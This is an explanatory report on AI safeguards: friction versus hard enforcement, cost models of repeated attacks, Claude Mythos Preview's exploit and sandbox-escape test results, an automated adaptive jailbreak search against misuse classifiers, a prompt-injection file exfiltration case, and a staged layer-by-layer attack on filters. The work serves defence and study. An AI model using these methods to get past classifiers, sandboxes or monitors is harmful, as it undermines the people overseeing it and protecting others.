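# Friction and Hard Enforcement in AI Safeguards When Attackers Automate

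## What friction and hard enforcement mean

AI safeguards are the measures developers use to keep people from using a model for harm, and to limit the damage when an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) does something it should not. A developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or run a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. It may also set a rate limit, which caps how much one account can ask in a given time, ban accounts, or check who its customers are. Developers can run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can access. Some of these measures work because getting past them takes effort, while others block an act by applying a rule beyond the attacker's control, however often the attacker tries. This difference matters more once attackers can use capable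 models to make the attempts.

In April 2026, security researchers at Anthropic distinguished between defences that rely on friction and those that impose hard barriers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a new model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers warned that defences may become much weaker if they work mainly by making an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", because models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expected hard barriers to remain important. This was a forecast based on Anthropic's own tests.

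Three days later, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) turned the warning into advice for other companies. Its examples of friction are the extra hops an intruder must make between machines, rate limits, services on unusual network ports, and login codes sent by text message. It recommends controls that hold against an attacker with "unlimited patience": credentials bound to a piece of hardware, tokens that expire, and network paths that do not exist. Most of its examples of friction concern ordinary corporate networks, but rate limits are also a standard safeguard around AI models.

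### Work factors and security boundaries

The idea is older than language models. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder borrowed the concept of a work factor from physical security. It compares the effort needed to get around a protection with the likely attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all. A computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

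Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that many computer protections have no work factor to calculate, because systematic attempts may be logically unable to defeat them. The attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation, and they thought it very difficult to estimate how long that would take. They also took the idea of compromise recording from physical security. A thief can get past an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the owner will notice. They doubted that this carried over well to computers, where a clever intruder can undo the damage and alter the records.

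Work factors have since come back as a way to judge AI safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could have testers play the attacker to estimate the effort needed to evade its safeguards, then use that estimate in a quantitative model of how much the safeguards would dissuade misuse. The method is meant to track risk continuously while the product is in use, which is necessary because effort estimates go out of date when attackers get better tools.

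Since 2018, Microsoft has published a related distinction for Windows, between security boundaries and defence-in-depth features, because it has to decide which reported flaws to repair. A security boundary logically separates code and data with different levels of trust, such as ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a flaw breaks a boundary and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. A defence-in-depth feature adds protection but may have limits built into its design, and Microsoft does not by default issue an update when someone finds a way round such a feature. It reasons that the bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a security boundary or another way in, such as tricking a user.

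Anthropic and Microsoft classify some defences differently. Kernel address space layout randomisation, or KASLR, puts the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know where to write. W^X forbids any region of memory from being both writable and executable, which stops an attacker from writing a program into memory and running it there. Carlini and colleagues call both hard barriers. Microsoft lists KASLR, and a Windows feature close to W^X, among the defence-in-depth features it does not promise to fix. The Anthropic post itself reports exploits in which the model used one flaw to learn the kernel's location and another to write there.

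The two lists seem to apply different tests. Microsoft considers whether a bypass by itself lets an attacker cross a boundary between trust levels, while Carlini and colleagues consider whether an attacker can get through by persistence alone. KASLR resists guessing well but gives no protection once the kernel's location leaks, so it is a hard barrier only while that location stays secret.

### Three kinds of protection

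Friction is protection that works only as long as getting past a safeguard takes more effort, time or money than the attacker is willing to spend. The attacker may be a person, a person using a model, or an AI agent acting on its own.

Hard enforcement blocks an action through a rule or by leaving no path to it, and repeated attempts do not weaken that protection. It fails only through a defect, an exception or a false assumption.

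Detection and response lets attempts happen, but the operator notices them and imposes a consequence, such as a ban. It builds on the idea of a padlock on a flimsy cabinet, where a break-in leaves visible damage, and adds someone who acts on that damage.

The same measure can be hard enforcement or friction, depending on what it is meant to prevent. A rate limit enforced on the developer's servers is hard enforcement against a single account, which cannot exceed it. But it is only friction against someone trying to collect a great many answers, because that person can open more accounts. Calling a safeguard "hard" is therefore not very informative without specifying which act it prevents, and by whom.

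### Four tests for sorting a safeguard

The most useful test of a safeguard follows from Anthropic's phrase about patience, and is whether the safeguard would hold if attempts were free and unlimited. Refusals do badly on this test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers measure jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should stop), includes an experiment in which the attacker repeated the same questions word for word. The attack appeared to succeed on 100% of requests when the check looked only for the phrases models use to refuse, on 50% when another language model graded the answers, and on about 42% in an informal manual review. The lower figures are the better ones to use, since an answer without a refusal may still be useless. Even so, a model that refuses a request once may give a harmful answer to the identical request later.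 Keeping a password out of the sandbox works better because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out, an agent cannot leak credentials that never enter its environment, whether the cause is a user, the model or an outsider.

Safeguards also differ in what they rest on: a secret, a learned judgment, an outside rule or a missing path. A secret works until someone guesses it or it leaks, and making it longer protects only against guessing. Refusals and classifiers rest on judgment learned from examples, which will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic's engineers say that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases. An outside rule is a fixed condition that a separate program checks, such as a list of the network addresses an agent may contact, and the wording of a request cannot change that list. A missing path needs no check because the connection does not exist. For rules,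 Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to list what is permitted and deny everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, so users complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Protection also depends on what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. The attacker may lose nothing, the fee for one query, an account, or a verified identity that is hard to replace. A failed attempt may even help in an adaptive attack, where the attacker uses the defence's response to each attempt to revise the next, because a visible refusal gives information about what to change. Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore offer very different protection if one developer lets a blocked user try again at once and the other closes the account.

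Finally, when a person or program can grant exceptions to a rule, the rule is only as hard to get around as that person or program is to persuade. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides command by command whether the restrictions apply. A persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user's click can get a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests, which makes the clicks a real weakness. For Claude Cowork, a product for people who may not be able to read computer commands, the company first put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. No component outside had the authority to lift the restrictions. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out because the product had become unusable when the virtual machine failed to start,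 but the machine still enforces file and network limits on the code the agent runs. Similarly, Microsoft does not count the line between an administrator and the Windows kernel as a boundary, because administrators can switch off security features.

### How each kind fails

Friction probably weakens gradually as attempts get cheaper, rather than failing on a particular day. If the cost of an attempt falls by half, so does the cost of getting through, and each fall brings in attackers who could not afford it before. A developer who tracks only the success rate of single attempts may see no change.

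Hard enforcement works until someone finds a defect, and then it fails at once for everyone who knows about it. This happened with Claude Cowork, whose network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The attack required no persistence, since the filter was built on the false assumption that any transfer to an approved destination was safe. Anthropic replaced it with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so the same trick should now fail however many times an attacker tries it.

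Cheap attempts still matter to hard enforcement, because finding defects takes many tries. Carlini and colleagues ran their model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that let an outsider crash machines, cost under $50. They note that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. The search for an implementation error that Saltzer and Schroeder described therefore has a price, and that price is falling. Hard enforcement still differs from friction, but the difference is narrower. Repairing a defect closes that route, at least on machines that receive the repair, while a safeguard that relies on learned judgment still makes some errors after every improvement.

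Detection and response can also fail if the operator does not notice the attack, acts too late, or imposes a consequence the attacker does not mind.

### A worked example

In this invented example, each attempt to get past a safeguard has a probability p = 0.001 of success, independent of earlier attempts. Somebody who tries ten times will almost certainly fail. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 99% for N = 5,000.

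An attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts for each success, which here is 1,000. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost per success, including failed attempts, is c/p. At $10 an attempt, which might pay for a few minutes of skilled labour, a success costs $10,000, while at ten cents an attempt it costs $100.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so assuming independence can make an attacker's estimated chance of success too high or too low. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks that draw many samples and keep the first success, stresses that the samples have to be "genuinely different attempts". Sending one fixed request 5,000 times to a system that always answers identically amounts to a single attempt. Targets also vary, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success as unknown and describes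 it with a probability distribution. Suppose that one harmful request in ten has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have none. The average is still 0.001, but 5,000 attempts at each request will succeed on about 10% of the requests, compared with 99% if every request had the average chance. Adaptive attackers learn from each failure, so for them the estimate is too low.

Measured figures fall in between. On a test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads, meant to turn it against its user), Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones, an increase of fifty times or more. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 100 would be 9.5%. The measured rate may be lower because some targets are harder to attack than others, but the published numbers aren't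 enough to confirm this.

If the operator in the illustration also catches each attempt with probability d = 0.05 and closes the account when it does, each attempt either succeeds, gets caught, or fails unnoticed and lets the attacker try again. Unnoticed failures only delay the outcome, so the chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is p/(p + d) = 0.001/0.051, or about 2%. Success was nearly certain without detection, so the detector greatly reduces the risk even though it misses 95% of individual attempts. The average account lasts fewer than twenty attempts.

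This holds for an attacker with one account. Each account fails with probability d/(p + d), so the chance that at least one of a hundred replaceable accounts succeeds is 1 − (d/(p + d))^100, about 86%. An attacker who keeps buying accounts until one works needs (p + d)/p of them on average, or 51 here. If each account costs a, the expected cost of a success is c/p + a(p + d)/p. The table gives this cost for three attempt prices and two account prices.

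| Cost of one attempt | Cost per success, no detection | With bans, new account costs $1 | With bans, new account costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10,000 | $10,051 | $61,000 |
| $0.10 | $100 | $151 | $51,100 |
| $0.001 | $1 | $52 | $51,001 |

As attempts become cheaper, the protection in the second column nearly disappears. The ban adds the same amount in every row, $51 when accounts are cheap and $51,000 when they are expensive. Bans are worth only the cost of a new account multiplied by the number of accounts the operator forces the attacker to use up. Opening an account can require a payment card, a phone number, an identity document or a waiting period. An attacker who automates registration lowers the cost of each account, just as using a model lowers the cost of each attempt.

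The 86% also depends on the operator treating the hundred accounts as unrelated. If catching one exposes the rest, for example through a shared payment card, the hundred accounts work more like one, and the attacker's chance falls back towards 2%.

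## Software defences tested by Claude Mythos Preview

Sandboxes for AI agents run on ordinary software. A container, a common lightweight sandbox, shares its host machine's operating system kernel, usually Linux. A virtual machine depends on a program called a monitor to keep the simulated computer separate from the real one. The servers that count an account's requests or hold a model's weights rely on similar software, and an attacker who takes over that software can ignore the rules it applies. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview against kernels, browsers and virtual machine monitors thousands of times, and published failures as well as successes. The results give a first measure of how far the software beneath many AI safeguards can be trusted.

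### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A software flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code. Epoch AI, a research organisation, treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate capabilities, and calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then searched the files, starting with the highest-ranked, and a final copy checked their reports. The OpenBSD search and several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, both used this method. The OpenBSD search cost under $20,000, and the FFmpeg runs cost about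 $10,000.

Human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model flagged sound code. False alarms add work to a search because somebody has to check them. They matter less for exploits, since running an exploit shows whether it works.

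The best-known exploit figures come from tests on Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports its pre-release tests, describes 50 groups of crashes with five trials each. If the 181 successes came from these 250 trials, the success rate was 72%.

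Almost all of the 181 successful runs used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed the crashes those bugs caused, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Over the whole evaluation it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other layered defences, so a success meant running code inside a test version of the engine, which falls far short of taking over a user's computer.

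Carlini and colleagues report a separate exploit that combined four flaws to escape both the browser sandbox and the operating system sandbox, but they withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched. Defenders have used the model on the same code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes fixing an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs with help from this and other models.

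The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux memory flaws filed in 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. Each successful exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Nobody helped the model after the first prompt. The researchers describe two of the exploits at length. The simpler one took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the more complex one took under a day and cost under $2,000. They say such work has usually taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

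Those prices exclude failed attempts, but more than half of attempts succeeded, so the cost per success is less than twice the average cost of an attempt. Some conditions favoured the model. Both documented exploits need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines do not grant. The flaws were also public, and in a few cases the model referred to published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues doubt that prior knowledge explains the results, because they had seen similarly sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

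### What held

After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences without singling out one layer, so it is unclear whether a hard barrier stopped the model or whether overcoming the combined obstacles would have taken more effort than the researchers funded.

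Mythos Preview also failed to fully break a virtual machine monitor, though it came closer. The monitor's developers wrote it in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents memory corruption. But code that interacts with hardware has to handle raw memory, so such languages let programmers suspend the guarantee in marked sections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of these sections that let a program inside the virtual machine corrupt memory on the host. An attacker could easily crash the host this way, but the model did not manage to take control of it.

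In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user told an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview to escape from a sandboxed computer that could contact only a few approved services. The model gained broad internet access through what the system card calls a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit". Outside testers found an early version highly capable of escaping sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes. In a harder test, it found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with current patches.

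Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulation had no active defenders. It could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on attacks with many steps. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, the institute also found that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

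These failures are weaker evidence than the successes. The outside testers found that performance was still rising at the most computation they allowed, and Anthropic has since built stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running a common file-sharing service. The usual defences did not apply because the compiler setting that FreeBSD used left the affected memory without its normal guard value, and FreeBSD does not randomise where its kernel loads. Carlini and colleagues say that from reading the code they might have expected the guard value to block the attack. They noticed that it was missing only because the exploit worked.

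### The same flaws with defences switched on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection standard defences add. The researchers gathered 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. For each flaw, agents received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into an exploit. The researchers first ran every task with certain defences off, then turned those defences on and reran the solved tasks. The table gives successes with the defences off and on.

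| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The defences cut Mythos Preview's successes by 71% and those of the four weakest models to zero. The developers' misuse filters were off during these runs. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, but the prompts were not designed to evade them.

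The published costs allow a rough estimate of how much the defences raise the price of an exploit. With defences off, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 on each of the 898 tasks, or about $31,000 in all, which is roughly $260 per success. If it had cost the same to run with defences on, and the tasks it failed with defences off had stayed unsolved, its 21 successes would have cost nearly $1,500 each. On those assumptions, the defences multiply the price by almost six, which is useful but not enough to deter an attacker with money.

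This average may combine flaws that the defences make impossible to exploit with flaws that only take longer to exploit, and one two-hour attempt cannot distinguish them. With defences off, Mythos Preview was still adding successes after six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 reached about 15 within the first half hour and gained almost nothing after that. Persistence thus helps only a model capable of the next step. Wang and colleagues did not run the six-hour test with defences on, which would have shown more directly whether longer attempts overcome the defences.

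In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) left every standard V8 defence on from the start, including V8's internal sandbox, which confines damage to the memory where a web page's objects live. For each of 41 known bugs, they gave the models the patch that fixed it and 300 turns to build an exploit. Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the bugs. None of the eight public models did so in the main test, although GPT-5.5 did on one bug when it ran in OpenAI's own programming tool.

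*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 21 bugs for Mythos Preview after adding a second set of runs that automatically prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. The three extra bugs suggest that further attempts were still useful, though the change in prompting may also have helped. Full code execution here is comparable to controlling a single browser tab, and an attacker would still have to get past the browser's outer sandbox.

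### KASLR and W^X

Anthropic counts KASLR, the random placement of the kernel in memory, as a hard barrier, but this classification is disputed, and tests of Mythos Preview provide relevant evidence. Carlini and colleagues describe nearly a dozen exploits in which the model combined two, three or four flaws to take over a Linux machine. They also found a way past KASLR that needed no memory error, because the kernel exposes one of its addresses to ordinary programs by design.

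KASLR is friction in practice, although there is some basis for Anthropic's label of hard enforcement. A wrong guess about kernel memory usually crashes the machine, so an attacker cannot simply keep guessing. The attacker needs a leak instead, which is a defect, and hard enforcement normally fails through defects. But a leak in almost any part of the kernel can reveal the kernel's secret location, and repairing one leaves the others. KASLR therefore makes an attacker find one more flaw, and these experiments show that flaws are becoming easier to find.

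W^X, the ban on memory that is both writable and executable, is hard enforcement. It does not rely on a secret, so an attacker who knows the whole memory layout still has to find a way to change a region's permissions, and trying again does not help. But W^X forbids only a narrow act. An attacker can take over a program without breaking the rule by chaining together pieces of code already in its memory, as Mythos Preview did on FreeBSD. W^X is also harder to apply in browsers, because their JavaScript engines generate machine code while a page is running and need a controlled way to make it executable.

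Neither benchmark measures the effect of KASLR or W^X on its own. ExploitGym changed KASLR together with a setting that blocks ordinary programs from large parts of the kernel. The fall from 12 kernel exploits to 3 may owe as much to that setting, which is closer to removing a route of attack. ExploitGym did not switch W^X off.

### Smaller models and the cost of finding flaws

The security company Aisle tested how much these results depend on an exceptional model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty FreeBSD function on its own, with an explanation of its purpose. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). On the subtler OpenBSD bug, only one of the eight recovered the full chain of reasoning.

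Selecting the right function is a large part of the work, and Fort says the experiment does not show small models discovering or exploiting flaws from start to finish. A reader's objection led to a second test, in which six models each examined the original and repaired code three times. They found the FreeBSD flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Someone searching a whole kernel with such models would get many false alarms. Fort also told models which defences were missing and asked how they would exploit the flaw. Their answers looked plausible, but nobody ran them.

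Aisle sells a system for finding flaws, so it has an interest in arguing that the system around a model matters more than the model. Other evidence partly supports this argument. In a replication by Vidoc, described by the technology news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Aisle later compared public records and counted three FreeBSD flaws for itself and three for Anthropic in the same release cycle.

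Taken with the ExploitGym table, this suggests that finding flaws became easy before exploiting them did. In spring 2026, many models could recognise a serious flaw when pointed to the right code, but only a few could exploit one with standard defences on. By then, a company that relied on nobody reading its old code had lost most of that protection.

### Real walls and the gaps between them

In *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, the security consultancy TrustedSec argues that much of the alarm confuses persistence with an ability to ignore controls. A blocked program stays blocked, and a machine with no route to another part of the network "does not acquire a route because someone wrote a better prompt". A login device that will not release a credential to a fake website still won't, however convincing the email that led the user there. A model adds persistence in searching for places where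 an organisation applied these controls inconsistently. TrustedSec thinks almost every organisation has such places, because of old exceptions and controls left in a mode that only records violations.

The main example is WordPress, the website software. Adam Kues of the firm Searchlight Cyber set four agents to look for a way into a typical installation without logging in, and told them to keep going if their first attempts failed. The agents found a chain of flaws that led to administrator access on a default installation. No hard barrier blocked the attack, since the vulnerable function was open to the internet and required no password. A similar flaw on an isolated internal server would have been far less useful to an attacker, who would first have needed a way to reach it.

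TrustedSec's argument fits the evidence from FreeBSD and the correctly configured sandbox, but TrustedSec is less careful in its list of walls. The list includes memory randomisation, which TrustedSec describes as friction when it says the defence makes attacks "harder, less reliable, and more expensive", and rate limits, which Anthropic counts as friction.

Elze (2026) concedes more in an earlier TrustedSec article, *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, writing that the industry has leaned on inefficiency "more than it wants to admit". He also argues that designers ended past waves of attacks by changing what attackers could target. Browser makers removed plug-ins that criminals had exploited for years, and shops began encrypting card data before it reached the tills that thieves were searching. In this report's terms, both changes replaced friction with a missing path.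 Elze adds that most break-ins still start with stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws, so the exploits in these experiments are not yet the main danger for most organisations.

### Memory protection in hardware

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is a harder test than any of the defences above. It builds on an ARM processor feature that attaches a short tag to each piece of memory and to each pointer, the value a program uses to find that memory. The chip blocks an access if the tags differ. MIE combines a rule with a secret, because an attacker who guesses the right tag gets through, but a wrong guess normally crashes the program or the machine. Apple spent five years developing MIE and says it disrupts every publicly known exploit chain against current iPhones.

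In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced the first public macOS kernel exploit to work with Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) turned on. The exploit let an ordinary user of a Mac with an M5 chip take full control of the machine. Mythos Preview helped Calif's team find the two flaws it used and assisted throughout, so this was not a test of the model alone. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, and that getting past a new defence without human experts "can be tricky". The team found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May.

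Six days is very little time to defeat a defence this strong, though the attackers included specialists whom few criminal groups could hire. The exploit is also a single success, and Calif has not said how many other flaws it tried that MIE made useless. Calif's July follow-up, *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, describes the protection as "a mesh of overlapping filters" that blocks many kinds of flaw, which would leave an attacker searching for the ones it does not block. After Apple fixed the two flaws in macOS 26.6, Calif published them and invited people and AI systems to build their own exploits.

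## An automated search for jailbreaks of misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier's mistakes differ from the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, because no single line of code causes the classifier to misjudge a request. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford showed that a program can search for these mistakes automatically. The program got past the classifiers guarding two leading models, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

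### Searching a learned boundary

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen users' messages to Claude and its replies, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the first version on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

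Training gives a classifier a boundary between the texts it blocks and the texts it allows, and this boundary only roughly follows the written rules. Each query shows whether the classifier blocks a particular text, so an attacker who can send enough queries can search for a plainly harmful text that it allows.

People first searched for jailbreaks by hand. They mainly wanted universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, because someone trying to make a weapon needs a long series of answers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for an early version of Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders spent about 3,700 hours attacking it, over more than 300,000 chat interactions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Four participants got harmful answers to the eight target questions, but only one fully universal jailbreak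 was found. The testers averaged about 80 interactions an hour, so the result reflected human patience as well as the strength of the classifiers.

### What the automated search achieved

Davies and colleagues gave their program about as much information as an ordinary customer has. It could send queries and check whether the system blocked each one, but it had no access to the classifier's scores or inner workings, which many earlier automated attacks needed. It also did not use a library of known jailbreaks.

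In November 2025, the researchers attacked the Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse and the classifier that OpenAI used to screen biological requests to GPT-5. For each system, the program searched for text that would keep the classifier from flagging a harmful question placed after it. The researchers then tested the text it found on questions not used in the search. They graded the answers for specific technical details, so vague answers scored low. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%.

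| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries in the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the search | $330 | $210 |
| Cost per query | $0.0005 | $0.00026 |
| Average score on new questions | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 queries | 39.9% | 94.3% |

Simple follow-up prompting raised the scores against Anthropic's system to 68% on average and 80.4% for the best attempts. The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer and fall when those count as zero, so an attacker using one of these jailbreaks would still meet some blocks and refusals. The scores do not show which company had the better classifier, because Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system, while the researchers wrote a different set to match OpenAI's policies.

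Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten Constitutional Classifiers under these conditions. It also confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written one.

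### The price of a search

The program sent Anthropic's system more than twice as many queries as the human testers had, and like them it found one universal jailbreak. Its advantage was that each query took less human work. At the testers' average pace, 660,000 queries would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's system had changed in the meantime and the human testers also had to get past Claude's own refusals.

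The program succeeded because its attack was adaptive, not just because queries were cheap. Davies and colleagues also tried random text against a much simpler classifier, a small OpenAI model given a short set of instructions, and this never produced a jailbreak. The adaptive attack beat the same classifier in 25,000 to 30,000 queries. The two commercial systems took more than twenty times as many, so the companies' work on their classifiers made the search much longer, but a search of that length is still affordable at these prices.

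Developing the method cost far more than running it. Davies and colleagues spent months on research, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. An attacker pays for the research once and for a search with each jailbreak. If the research cost $300,000, an illustrative figure, the first jailbreak of Anthropic's system would cost $300,330. The average cost per jailbreak would fall to $3,330 after a hundred and $630 after a thousand. An attacker might well want more than one jailbreak, because developers retrain their classifiers and replace their models.

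Most of the friction therefore lies in the research, and anyone who obtains working code avoids it. Davies and colleagues withheld their code, the attack texts and some details of the method. They watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public paper, and concluded that this takes substantial further research. Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who would struggle to fill in the missing details. Capable coding models could shorten the work, although the study did not test this. The researchers expect that sophisticated attackers are already exploring similar ideas.

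### What the price leaves out

The program attacked only the classifiers. To get past the refusals trained into Claude and GPT-5, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that a person had found. The UK AI Security Institute considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on classifiers, so this step probably adds little effort, but the full attack still depended on some human work.

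The larger omission from the $210 is the cost of replacing banned accounts. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and their search triggered a very large number of flags. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary customer who did the same. If half of the 800,000 queries were flagged and OpenAI closed each account at its hundredth flag, the search would use up 4,000 accounts.

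Davies and colleagues also assumed that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same text. They did not test classifiers whose answers vary widely. Such variation would make each answer a less reliable guide to the next attempt.

### Stronger classifiers

After reproducing the attack, Anthropic looked for ways to make automated search less effective against a single classifier. Davies and colleagues report its early findings, which suggest three possible defences. Training a classifier on successful attack texts may help it recognise new ones. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may help even if each is vulnerable alone. Probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its text, may also be harder to fool.

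Anthropic had already moved to probes in Constitutional Classifiers++, which it described in January 2026. A probe screens every conversation with very little extra computation, because it reuses calculations Claude has already made. Suspicious conversations go to a stronger stage that combines probes with a classifier reading both sides of the exchange. Since the first stage does not refuse anything, Anthropic can make it oversensitive without annoying users. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first version. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

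Anthropic built the new system mainly to stop two other kinds of attack. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and has the model reassemble them. The other gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. These attacks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Some cut Claude's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%.

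Testers spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on Constitutional Classifiers++, and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. That is a better record than the first version's, but the automated search made 660,000 queries against the older system, more than three times as many. The result is good evidence that people will find the new classifiers hard to break, but much weaker evidence that a program making that many queries will.

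### Attacking one layer at a time

Developers also combine safeguards, typically a filter on requests, a model trained to refuse, and a filter on answers. If each layer independently lets through one attempt in a hundred, an attacker who has to get past all three with a single attempt will succeed about once in a million attempts. An attacker who can work on each layer separately and then combine what worked needs about a hundred attempts per layer, or 300 in total.

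In 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea with a staged attack called STACK. The researchers built a layered defence from openly available models and attacked it with requests about catastrophic weapons. Conventional attacks never succeeded, while STACK succeeded on 71% of requests when the attacker could see which layer had blocked a failed attempt. STACK still succeeded on 33% of requests when the researchers developed it on one defence and used it on another that they could not probe.

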